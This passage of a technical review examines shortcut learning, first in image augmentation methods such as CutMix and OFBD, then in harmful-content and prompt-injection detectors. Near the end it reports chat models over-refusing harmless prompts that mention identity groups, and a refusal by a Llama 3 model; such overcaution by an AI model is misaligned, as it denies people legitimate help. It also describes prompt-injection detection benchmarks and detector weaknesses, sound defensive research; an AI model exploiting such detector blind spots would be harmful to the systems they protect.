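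| with background mixup | 90.73 | 41.95 | 84.13 | 66.89 | 17.24 |
| BYOL | 87.30 | 42.83 | 79.30 | 58.03 | 21.27 |
| with Mixup | 85.70 | 41.00 | 78.61 | 56.27 | 22.34 |
| with CutMix | 86.52 | 45.88 | 79.74 | 56.46 | 23.28 |
| with background mixup | 89.30 | 39.94 | 81.28 | 63.83 | 17.45 |

With MoCo v2, CutMix raised background-only accuracy by 3.08 points and widened the gap by 1.79 points, while background mixup narrowed the gap by 3.40 points. The pattern was the same with BYOL. The CutMix results have no error bars, but the gap for untreated MoCo v2 varied by only about 0.36 points over three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain both increases.

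Background mixup improved MoCo v2's accuracy on random backgrounds by 6.55 points, but about half of that gain also appeared with same-class backgrounds. The test images contain objects pasted onto repeated strips of background, much like the images that background mixup makes for training, so the networks may simply have become better at classifying such images. The narrower gap between the two accuracies is better evidence that the networks rely less on backgrounds, because the similarity between training and test images should raise both accuracies about equally.

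Mo and colleagues also tried cutting out the object along a hard edge instead of blending it into the new background. This narrowed the MoCo v2 gap by only 1.91 points and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They attribute the better results from blending to its soft edge, which makes errors in the automatic maps matter less, and to a general benefit from blending images. A hard edge could also be a distracting cue.

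The CutMix result may not carry over fully to ordinary training with labels, where the network has to predict the class. In self-supervised training, the network has to recognise which image a patch came from, and the background helps with that. CutMix could still strengthen a background shortcut in ordinary training, because it gives labels to patches of background.

### How mixed labels preserve a shortcut

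Mixing random pairs doesn't necessarily break the link between labels and backgrounds. In Waterbirds, 95% of training images have a background that matches the bird, so both images do in about 90% of random pairs. Suppose Mixup blends an image of a waterbird on water, weighted 70%, with an image of a landbird on land, weighted 30%. The new label is 0.7 waterbird and the new background is 70% water, so a network can predict the label from the background alone.

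CutMix has the same problem because it splits the label between the two source images in proportion to their area. If three quarters of an image show a landbird on land and one quarter shows a waterbird on water, the proportions of land and water again match the label.

CMO changes which images CutMix pairs, but not how it divides the label. When it pastes a snow goose into a street scene, part of the label goes to the street image's class, so the network learns that the street is evidence for that class rather than irrelevant to whether the bird is a goose. Context-shift augmentation teaches this irrelevance more clearly by keeping the goose's label unchanged.

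Some patches contain no object. If the object fills the middle 16 by 16 pixels of a 32 by 32 image, and CutMix cuts an 8 by 8 patch centred at a random point, the patch misses the object about 44% of the time. A patch of this size covers only 6% of the new image, so it contributes little to the label. A 16 by 16 patch would almost always include some of the object, but larger patches can still miss an object that is small or off-centre.

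CMO makes these mistakes more frequent for rare classes. If each class supplies 1% of the patches on CIFAR-100-LT, the smallest class supplies about 20 times as many as it would at natural class frequencies. If its images all show grass, patches of grass with that class's label become about 20 times as common. These patches strengthen the association between grass and the rare class, which the common-class backgrounds weaken.

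### Which pixels affect the prediction?

Another way to study shortcuts is to measure how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. In *Learning to Detour*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for Mixup, CutMix and two methods designed to separate objects from backgrounds. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and examined five common object-background pairs: aeroplanes with sky, sheep with grass, cows with grass, boats with water and trains with tracks.

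They used integrated gradients, which changes a black image into the real one in small steps and measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel at each step. It then multiplies each pixel's average sensitivity by its total change to get that pixel's contribution. The background attribution ratio is the background's share of all these contributions. If the object contributes 30 units and the background 20, the ratio is 40%.

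In all five pairs, Mixup and CutMix led to a higher background share than the method Kwon and colleagues propose. Their graph does not include a network trained without augmentation, so it cannot show whether Mixup or CutMix increased reliance on the background.

However, Kwon and colleagues found that networks' activation maps overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects when the networks were trained with Mixup or CutMix. The overlap score was 48.3% without augmentation, 49.0% with Mixup and 49.2% with CutMix. These results don't suggest that either method drew the network toward the background. Integrated gradients also always gives a black pixel a contribution of zero, because the pixel matches the black baseline image. The method would therefore underestimate how much a network uses a black cow.

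The proposed method swaps backgrounds in a network's internal features instead of in pixels. It trains one set of features to predict the class and another to contain only background, then combines object features from one image with background features from another. This raised the overlap from 49.8% to 52.4%, but when swapping began after only two of the ten training passes, the overlap fell to 46.4%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to features that were not yet well separated. If the background features still contain part of the object, swapping trains the network on the wrong label.

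### Object-focused background debiasing

Object-focused background debiasing (OFBD; Chen et al., September 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to remove background shortcuts from long-tailed training. It combines a measure of how much backgrounds influence training, a version of CutMix that tries to keep the object, and a correction to the network's features.

The measure uses gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if each feature changed slightly. For class y after training pass t, let G_fg and G_bg be the total sizes of the gradients in the object and background regions. The background's share is

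R_t(y) = G_bg / (G_fg + G_bg).

Some classes have larger backgrounds than others, so Chen and colleagues subtract the background's average share during the first few training passes. If that share rises from 40% early in training to 43%, the shift is three percentage points.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, ordinary training gave an average shift of 0.4 for many-shot classes and 3.6 for few-shot classes. With OFBD, the shifts were −5.6 and −7.0. The larger few-shot shift under ordinary training supports the idea that scarcity makes training depend more on backgrounds. However, the measure includes only the size of the gradients, not their direction, so a large background gradient could mean that the network is learning either to use the background or to ignore it.

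A second measure compares a network's average background features with those of a network trained on balanced data. The difference was 0.86 for few-shot classes and 0.79 for many-shot classes, so rare classes deviated only slightly more. The mathematical argument for this effect gives only an upper limit on the deviation, proportional to 1/√n for a class of n images. That limit is ten times as high for a class of five images as for one of 500.

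#### Keeping the object and correcting the features

Foreground-guided CutMix proposes random rectangles in an image and uses a small selector network to choose six that should contain the object. It keeps each selected rectangle and replaces everything around it with another image. The rectangle's reward is 1 if the classifier then assigns the original image's class a higher probability than the other image's class, and 0 otherwise.

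The selector learns by comparing rectangles from the same image. If four of the six earn a reward, the average reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each successful rectangle gets a relative score of +0.71 and each unsuccessful one gets −1.41, so the selector learns to favour the successful ones. If all six succeed, the relative scores are zero.

The reward is somewhat circular because it comes from the classifier that the method is meant to correct. If the classifier recognises Arctic foxes by the snow, the selector can earn a reward for choosing a rectangle of snow. In practice, the selector tended to score objects higher, averaging 0.171 for object regions and 0.103 for background regions in its best configuration. Despite these averages, it may still keep some background that the classifier relies on.

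The second part, background-guided feature rectification, needs no extra training. It assumes that object features stand out from the average in an image, while background features are more uniform. It gives each location u a background score B_u between 0 and 1, then averages the features F_u with weights that depend on that score:

f′ = average of (1 − 0.5B_u)F_u over all locations.

A location that stands out by one standard deviation more than average gets a score of 0.27 and a weight of 0.87. One that stands out by one standard deviation less than average gets a score of 0.73 and a weight of 0.63. Even a location that is certainly background keeps at least half its weight.

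These scores distinguish objects from backgrounds moderately well. On ImageNet-LT, a random background location had a higher score than a random object location about 72% of the time. For few-shot classes, which most need the correction, the figure was slightly lower, at 70%.

Chen and colleagues added the two parts of OFBD, foreground-guided CutMix and feature rectification, to balanced contrastive learning on CIFAR-100-LT. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4% with foreground-guided CutMix alone, to 53.0% with feature rectification alone and to 54.2% with both. Using both raised few-shot accuracy from 33.1% to 40.3%. OFBD also improved accuracy on balanced data, by 2.1 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so its benefit isn't limited to rare classes.

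The selector's contribution is less certain. In a comparison of ways to choose the rectangle, random selection reached 52.2%, selection by activation map 52.6% and the trained selector 54.2%. But 54.2% is also the score for the full method, which includes feature rectification. If the other versions were tested without rectification, the fair comparison is with the selector's score without it, 53.4%, and the selector's advantage over activation maps is about 0.8 points instead of 1.6.

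#### What happened when the backgrounds changed

Chen and colleagues then tested balanced contrastive learning on altered images from ImageNet-LT, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Without OFBD | With OFBD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 40.18 | 41.99 | +1.81 |
| Background only | 20.15 | 18.91 | −1.24 |
| Swapped background | 31.21 | 38.23 | +7.02 |

Accuracy rose by seven points on swapped backgrounds but by only 1.14 points on unaltered images, which is good evidence that OFBD did more than improve general accuracy. The network still recognised almost one image in five from the background alone, with 1,000 classes to choose from, but this is compatible with the gain on swapped backgrounds.

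A network can learn to give an object more weight than a conflicting background while still using the background as evidence. Suppose the object adds 2 to the score of its own class and a swapped background adds 3 to the score of another, so the network predicts the wrong class. If training raises the object's contribution to 4, the network predicts the right class, but the background still adds 3 to the wrong one. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern among ordinary ImageNet models, where more accurate models tended to do better both on backgrounds alone and on objects with the wrong background.

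Feature rectification may also have little effect when no object is present. It measures how much each location stands out from others in the same image, so in a picture of an empty beach, some part of the beach will stand out more than the rest and keep most of its weight.

The background-only images may still contain information about the object. A mask that misses an animal's tail leaves the tail in the picture, and the shape of the removed area can reveal what was there. Chen and colleagues made masks automatically, using a pretrained classifier's activation map to find the object and the segmentation model SAM to outline it. Errors in these masks affect both networks, but they could keep background-only accuracy high even if a network made no use of real backgrounds.

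The swapped-background result may overstate the improvement. OFBD trains on images with replaced backgrounds, so some of the seven-point gain could come from training on pasted scenes rather than from reduced reliance on the background. A test with same-class backgrounds would separate the two effects, but the experiment doesn't include one. It also covers only one baseline and has no error bars. Reduced background dependence is still the most likely explanation for much of the gain.

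#### Costs for common classes

At an imbalance ratio of 100, OFBD left the many-shot accuracy of balanced contrastive learning almost unchanged. At higher ratios, the common classes lost accuracy (all figures in per cent):

| Imbalance ratio | Many-shot classes | Few-shot classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66.60 → 65.37 | 26.33 → 30.08 | 46.30 → 47.20 |
| 300 | 68.00 → 65.10 | 26.09 → 29.59 | 44.62 → 45.78 |
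| 400 | 68.33 → 64.60 | 24.04 → 27.70 | 42.99 → 44.16 |

The loss for common classes grew from 1.23 to 3.73 points, while the gain for rare classes stayed between 3.5 and 3.8. The results on balanced data suggest that focusing on objects doesn't necessarily harm well-represented classes. The losses may reflect the usual trade-off between common and rare classes, in which common classes lose more as rare examples become scarcer. A harm detector with an imbalance ratio of 999 could lose more points on harmless content, though two-class results may not follow the same trend.

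Chen and colleagues acknowledge that OFBD relies on locating objects accurately, and that objects may be harder to handle when they are hidden, very small or closely entangled with their surroundings. Harmful content is often entangled in this way. For example, a picture can be harmful because of how its parts relate to each other.

### Splice artefacts

Splicing an object into a new background can introduce a new shortcut if the join is visible, however well the object and background are chosen. The splice artefact might be a sharp edge, a change in lighting or a difference in image quality. If only rare-class images contain a splice, every splice in the training data indicates the rare class.

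Suppose the training data contain 1,000 images from a rare class, including repeats, and 1,000 from a common class. The usefulness of the splice as a cue depends on how often it appears in each:

| Rare images with a splice | Common images with a splice | Rare share of spliced images | Rare share of unspliced images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

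In the first row, a classifier can identify 80% of the rare images by their splices, without using the objects. Among unspliced training images, the common class is five times as frequent as the rare one, so the classifier also learns that an unspliced image is probably not from the rare class. This is the larger problem, because the ordinary images it sees in use contain no splices. The augmentation meant to help the rare class would then make the classifier miss it more often.

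Splicing common images at the same rate as rare ones removes this cue, as the last row shows, but splicing them at a different rate does not fully remove it. The joins also need to look alike in both classes. If rare objects always have hard edges and common objects have soft ones, the type of edge predicts the class. If rare objects are always placed in unfamiliar scenes and common objects in familiar ones, a mismatch between object and scene also predicts the class.

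CMO has a mild version of this problem. Rectangles appear throughout its training images, so a rectangle alone doesn't indicate a rare class. But under class-balanced patch sampling, the content inside the rectangle is much more likely to come from a rare class than the content around it. On CIFAR-100-LT, training without CMO for the final three passes may have reduced any reliance on this cue.

Another precaution is to vary the joins. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) trained object detectors on pasted objects and blended the edges in several ways so that the detectors would not depend on one kind of edge. Varied blending helps most when every pasted object would otherwise have the same edge. It doesn't replace splicing all classes equally, because a classifier may learn to recognise several kinds of edge.

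The same-class test of Xiao and colleagues applies the control at evaluation. Any mixing method can be checked in an equivalent way, by cutting out an object and pasting it back into its own image or into another image of the same class. If predictions change substantially, the classifier is reacting to the pasting as well as to the new context.

### One shortcut in place of another

Removing one misleading cue can increase reliance on another. Suppose the scenery predicts the correct class in 95% of training images, a nearby object predicts it in 90%, and the object being classified is hard to recognise. Randomising the scenery makes the nearby object the most predictive of the easy cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), is named after this problem.

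Context mixing is particularly likely to replace one shortcut with another because people have to decide what counts as context. Chen and colleagues give the example of tennis rackets, which often appear with people. Even after the court behind the player is replaced, a rectangle around the racket may still include the player's hand. The network could then learn to recognise a racket by the hand instead of the court.

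The size of an object can also be a shortcut. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, so it had no scenery to learn from. It still scored about 23% on background-only images, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the visible size of the area where the object had been. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored about 15%, perhaps because size is harder to measure in those images.

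A classifier that does well on a single background test may therefore still rely on other cues, such as the object's size, a nearby object or how the image was prepared. Each suspected cue needs its own test, and a method that reduces reliance on one should not worsen results on the others.

### Choosing which examples to mix

Mixing can target a shortcut more directly when the groups are known. One option is to mix examples with the same label but different backgrounds. For example, blending a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water produces a picture with both backgrounds, still labeled "waterbird". Another option is to mix examples with the same background but different labels, so that the proportions of land and water no longer indicate each bird's share of the label.

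Both options avoid the problem of random pairs, but neither adds much new information about a very small group. In Waterbirds, pairing each image of a waterbird on land with each image of a waterbird on water gives 59,192 pairs, but these include only 56 images of waterbirds on land. In the corpus, pairing harmful messages from the forum with harmful messages from elsewhere would give 900 pairs, all using the same ten messages from elsewhere.

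Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, combine mixing with a correction for group sizes. Their Group MixUp combines existing examples to create more for small groups. The correction extends logit adjustment from classes to groups. In the corpus, it would multiply the odds of harm by 111 for forum messages and by 8,991 for messages from elsewhere. The second factor is 81 times the first, which exactly offsets the forum's higher odds of harm.

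The method trains a second network to favour easy cues and uses that network's predictions to estimate the background, so it doesn't require a background label for every example. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 6.03 points over the best previous method on coloured digits when only 0.5% of the examples were in the minority group. This figure reflects the combined effect of the correction and the mixing, so it doesn't show how much Group MixUp contributed.

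*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues) also creates examples for small groups without using group labels in training. It starts with an ordinary classifier and selects images on which that classifier has a low loss. Most of these images belong to the large groups, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

For each image, they gradually hide pixels, starting with those that contribute least to the prediction. The loss changes little at first, then rises sharply when the hidden area reaches the part the classifier depends on. They use this turning point to divide the image into an important part and a less important part. They combine the important part of one image with the less important part of an image from another class, fill any gaps with an average colour, and retrain only the last layer. If the important part is the bird, combining a waterbird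 on water with a landbird on land can produce a waterbird on land.

The part of an image that a classifier attends to most is not always the part that determines the label. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier attended more to the bird than to the background in Waterbirds. In Dominoes, where each image joins a photograph to a handwritten digit and the photograph determines the label, the classifier attended more to the misleading digit. The researchers therefore try assuming that the high-attention part determines the label, then that the low-attention part does, and keep the assumption that works better on validation data.

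Context mixing would strengthen the shortcut if it kept the wrong part of the image. In Dominoes, it would keep the digit and its associated label while replacing the photograph, which teaches the classifier that the digit determines the class. To reveal this mistake, the validation data must include enough examples where the digit doesn't match its usual label. Greater attention to the object also doesn't prove that a classifier avoids shortcuts, since ordinary training on Waterbirds can still give poor worst-group accuracy.

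### When the background helps

Removing every association between class and background can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on images with random backgrounds. Every class went through the same process, so a splice didn't indicate any particular class. The network was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original images, and its background gap almost disappeared, but it was less accurate on unaltered images.

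They also found that ordinary networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This probably overstates how often the background contains essential information, because an image counted toward the 35% if the network classified the original correctly but got it wrong with a random background. Some of these errors could have come from misleading scenery in the new background or visible pasting, rather than the loss of helpful scenery. Backgrounds can still help when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

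For this reason, a random new context is not always the best one. *Modeling Visual Context Is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018) found that pasting objects into suitable surroundings improved object detection, while ignoring the surroundings could make it worse. Detectors must locate objects as well as name them, so plausible surroundings may matter more in detection than in classification. But using only plausible scenes preserves some of the original association between object and background. A network trained on boats pasted onto many rivers and lakes may still not learn to recognise a boat on a trailer.

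## What irrelevant cues do harmful-content detectors learn?

Detectors of harmful text can learn to rely on a message's topic, its author's style, the names of social groups, alarming words, length, phrasing, or the dataset it came from. These cues are like the background in a photograph. Most of them predict harm in the training data because of how people collected the examples, and some have caused many false alarms in tests.

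Text has no visible boundary between harmful content and background, so the same word can belong to either. For example, "football" is background in a sexist remark about a football commentator, but part of the harmful content in a threat to attack a football crowd.

### Topic and author

Random samples of social media posts contain little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers who need thousands of abusive examples therefore search for keywords that tend to accompany abuse, or collect posts from pages about heated topics.

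Collecting harmful and harmless examples from different sources can create an association that ordinary traffic doesn't have. Suppose 1% of all messages mention football, and abuse is equally common in messages with and without the word. If a team takes its abusive examples from football threads and its harmless ones from everywhere, nearly all the abusive examples will mention football, but only about 1% of the harmless ones will. The likelihood ratio for a mention of football is then about 100 in the training data, compared with 1 in actual traffic.

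Wiegand and colleagues compared six public datasets. Three began with a random sample, to which researchers added more abuse, and three covered topics that researchers had chosen. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple text classifier, FastText, on each. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of a class's predictions that are correct with the share of that class's posts that the classifier finds, and averaged the scores for the abusive and harmless classes. All figures are in per cent, and the last column averages the scores on the other five datasets:

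| Training dataset | Starting point | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Random sample | 76.9 | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Random sample | 75.9 | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Random sample | 64.7 | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | Chosen topics | 51.3 | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | Chosen topics | 44.4 | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | Chosen topics | 32.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 |

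The Waseem dataset contains 16,165 tweets. Detectors score higher on it than expected, given that abusive words are easy to learn and relatively few of its abusive tweets contain them. Many of its tweets discuss women in sport, particularly as football commentators, and those tweets are often sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, which also consists of tweets, the corresponding words are nearly all swear words and insults.

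To test the effect of the topic, Wiegand and colleagues took the classifier trained on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were wrong.

The topic may not explain all of these false alarms. Abusive tweets make up 35% of the Waseem data, far more than on Twitter, so the classifier probably flags too many tweets on any subject. A second sample without the sports words would have separated the two causes. There is cleaner evidence that the classifier relies on topic: removing just 25 topic words that Wiegand and colleagues thought were unrelated to abuse from the Waseem data lowered the F1 score from 80.5% to 74.7%.

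In the same dataset, one person wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. On a random split, a classifier can therefore score well by recognising these users' style or favourite subjects. Two research teams reported good results from classifiers that used information about authors, but both tested them only on this dataset.

Testing on another dataset can expose such cues, because they rarely carry over. The classifier trained on the Waseem data scored 60.9% on the Founta data, compared with 87.3% for one trained on Founta. A classifier that flagged nothing would score about 46%. But datasets also differ in their definitions of abuse and their source platforms, so shortcuts don't explain the whole drop. The average drops in the table don't consistently match sampling method either. The Waseem classifier lost the most, 22 points, but the Kumar classifier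 lost only eight, less than any of those trained on boosted random samples.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend collecting more random posts that contain the misleading words (most of these posts will be harmless) and limiting the number of posts per author. In the running corpus, limiting posts per author would matter if a few people had written most of the 90 harmful forum messages.

### Names of social groups

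Abusive comments often name the group they attack. If harmless comments in the training data seldom name that group, a detector can learn to treat the name itself as abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found this in a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

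The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of the test comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, roughly 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic, so the word alone would push a comment over a threshold of 0.5. The word's likelihood ratio would be about 13, compared with 9 for the gaming forum.

According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), such an association can arise at several stages of data collection, from who uses the platform, the labelers' prejudices, and how researchers choose which comments to label. Better sampling would address only the last of these.

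Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms until texts with each term were toxic as often as texts in the dataset overall. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. Otherwise, a detector could learn to treat long texts containing "gay" as harmless while still flagging short ones.

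Harmless comments containing the right terms were scarce, so the added passages came from Wikipedia articles. People checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were not toxic. The remedy used 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. Based on the rounded frequencies above, the term "gay" alone would have required about 3,200 of these.

The experiment has a good control, a third classifier trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages. Dixon and colleagues tested all three on 77,000 short sentences made by inserting 51 identity terms into toxic and harmless templates. They measured how far the false positive rate for each term was from the overall rate, then added up the differences:

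| Training data | Sum of differences in false positive rate | Ranking accuracy, ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With random article passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing identity terms | 52.94 | 0.959 |

The differences between terms fell by 29%, while ranking accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Ranking accuracy, usually called AUC, is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The control did slightly worse than the original classifier, so the improvement came from the terms, not the extra text.

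The printed sums are too large for a single classifier, whose differences across 51 terms can't add up to more than 51. Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times, so the sums probably cover all ten runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the additions and 10 points afterwards. That would still leave large differences between groups.

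The remedy also introduced a new cue, the source of the text, because every added passage was harmless and came from an encyclopaedia. A classifier could have learned that identity terms are harmless in encyclopaedic prose. But the test sentences are conversational, so at least some of what it learned carried over to a different style.

Researchers have since found a similar association in other data, including the CivilComments set. Evidence about current models is less direct because it comes from chat models' refusals rather than detectors' labels, although both could result from training data in which a group's name mostly appears alongside abuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that chat models are too quick to refuse harmless prompts that mention prominent identity groups. For example, a version of Llama 3 refused to respond to a speaker who described Judaism as their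 heritage and identity. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also studies refusals, using prompt templates in which only the group changes, and cites earlier findings of bias in the data used to train guardrails.

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found the opposite error in Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, which detected hateful language but missed stereotypes about groups. Its F1 score was 90% on one test set but close to 0% on others. This could mean that the model relies on hostile wording, but Meta didn't design it to detect every kind of social bias. Running Dixon and colleagues' harmless sentences through current guard models would test more directly whether group names still cause false alarms.

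### Alarming words

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model abandon its instructions and follow someone else's. Many such attacks contain the word "ignore", but so do ordinary questions about whether a programmer can ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, use the term over-defence for the false alarms that result when a detector relies on such words.

They built a test set called NotInject from words that are common in attacks but rare in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu compared results on these prompts with results on other harmless prompts and on real attacks, in per cent correct:

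| Detector | Harmless prompts with trigger words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

The first column alone overstates the effect of trigger words. PromptGuard flagged nearly every NotInject prompt, but it also flagged 73% of other harmless prompts. A better measure is the difference between the first two columns, which is about 26 points for PromptGuard and 30 for ProtectAIv2. Even this difference may not come entirely from the trigger words, because the two sets of harmless prompts cover different subjects.

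Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector can score well by flagging very little. Li and Liu compare the results with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scores almost that high, yet it misses 72% of the attacks.

Li and Liu's experiments with their own detector, InjecGuard, show how a small change to the training data can strengthen a cue. The original data contained few attacks in formats such as spreadsheets, emails and log files, so they generated 435 examples to fill these gaps. Attack detection rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.2% to 64.3%. The new attacks probably contained the usual trigger words, and no harmless examples in the same formats balanced them.

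Li and Liu tested the detector on every item in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find the words it had learned to associate with attacks. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing combinations of those words, added the prompts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose to 87.3%, and detection of attacks rose slightly, to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the same prompts raised its NotInject accuracy only to 68.1%, perhaps because it had already learned to rely on the words.

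Unlike the identity-term remedy, this method finds misleading words without needing a list of candidates. But it can find only words that trigger the detector on their own, so it would miss a harmless phrase that triggers the detector only when its words appear together.

The improvement on NotInject is also somewhat inflated, because the same language model wrote both the 1,000 training prompts and the test prompts from the same instructions. The detector could have learned both to recognise the style of these harmless prompts and to treat trigger words as less suspicious. Its accuracy on harmless prompts from other sources also rose, from 81.4% to 85.7%, so the benefit was not limited to that style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the work at a peer-reviewed conference under a new name, *PIGuard*.

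Current general-purpose guard models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate on NotInject prompts with three trigger words was 2.7% for Llama Guard 4, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 10.6% for Granite. Granite's rate was only 1.8% with one trigger word, so the words still appear to matter, although the counts are small (12 of 113 prompts with three trigger words and two of 113 with one).

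The low rates are not conclusive for specialised injection detectors. A general guard model that wasn't trained to recognise injections is less likely to learn their typical words, and may pass this test while missing the attacks, as Llama Guard 3 did. *CAPTURE* (2025) makes the test more specific by placing harmless prompts with trigger words in a particular application's context, such as films or shares. It also trains detectors on such prompts.

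### The way a request is phrased

Some detectors use a language model's internal states instead of its written answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these states without changing the model. Probes need little computation, and several studies report that they separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether this accuracy survives a change of dataset. They trained probes on seven language models, with harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. The table gives the range of accuracies over all fourteen combinations:

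| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training datasets | Either | 98.8–100.0 |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0–30.5 |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4 |

The probes therefore missed most of the harmful prompts in datasets they were not trained on. Using larger language models did not help. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 caught none of the HarmBench prompts when its harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset.

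Grammatical form may explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe can separate the two training sets by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless, and would then label most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless. The experiment doesn't isolate this cue. The probes also do fairly well on Dolly, which contains many questions, and this suggests that they use other cues too.

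Next, Wang and colleagues trained probes on four harmful datasets, then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the prompts with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless and flagged the rest, apparently because the requests still looked like the harmful training examples.

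When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on how the requests were phrased. That is likely, but the rise in accuracy has a second explanation. In the earlier experiment, probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless even when they were harmful, so they could have labelled the rephrased prompts correctly just because the style was new. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would separate the two explanations. If the probes still labelled those prompts harmful, they would be using more than the phrasing.

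Some of the harmless rewrites may be unnatural because the instructions asked for words that resembled the dangerous ones in sound or spelling. But the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are naturally worded but contain words that sound dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data from the training sources, with accuracy mostly above 95%. This shows that the original test is too easy to demonstrate an understanding of harm. It doesn't by itself prove that the probes rely on irrelevant cues, since harmful requests often do contain different words from harmless ones.

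The language models may recognize harmful prompts more accurately than the probes do. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, they answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets. If so, the probes' mistakes would come from the few hundred examples used to train each one. However, the four datasets did not include the harmless rewrites, so it is unknown whether asking the models directly avoids the same mistakes.

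### The dataset as a cue

The probing results are the clearest example of a wider risk, which arises when harmful and harmless examples come from different datasets. Developers often combine datasets this way because few contain comparable examples of both. Any feature that distinguishes the sources then predicts the label, including punctuation, typical length, subject matter and whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

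Complete separation of harmful and harmless messages by source would be worse than the association in the running corpus. If all harmful messages came from the forum and all harmless ones from elsewhere, two of the four groups would be empty. Reweighting or resampling could not balance the groups, and the validation data would contain no examples to reveal the problem.

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether a detector has learned irrelevant cues. The paper attaches a small classifier to a frozen language model and trains the classifier on about 11,000 instructions, split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. The system refuses requests classified as clearly harmful and sends uncertain ones for closer examination.

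In Fang and colleagues' evaluation, the classifier reliably separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests. But the ordinary tasks were mathematics problems, database queries and general questions from three benchmarks, while the harmful requests came from a fourth. A classifier that recognised mathematics and database queries could score well on much of this test without learning what makes a request harmful. Fang and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, so we don't know whether their classifier used it. A better test would use harmful and harmless requests from the same source and on the same subjects.

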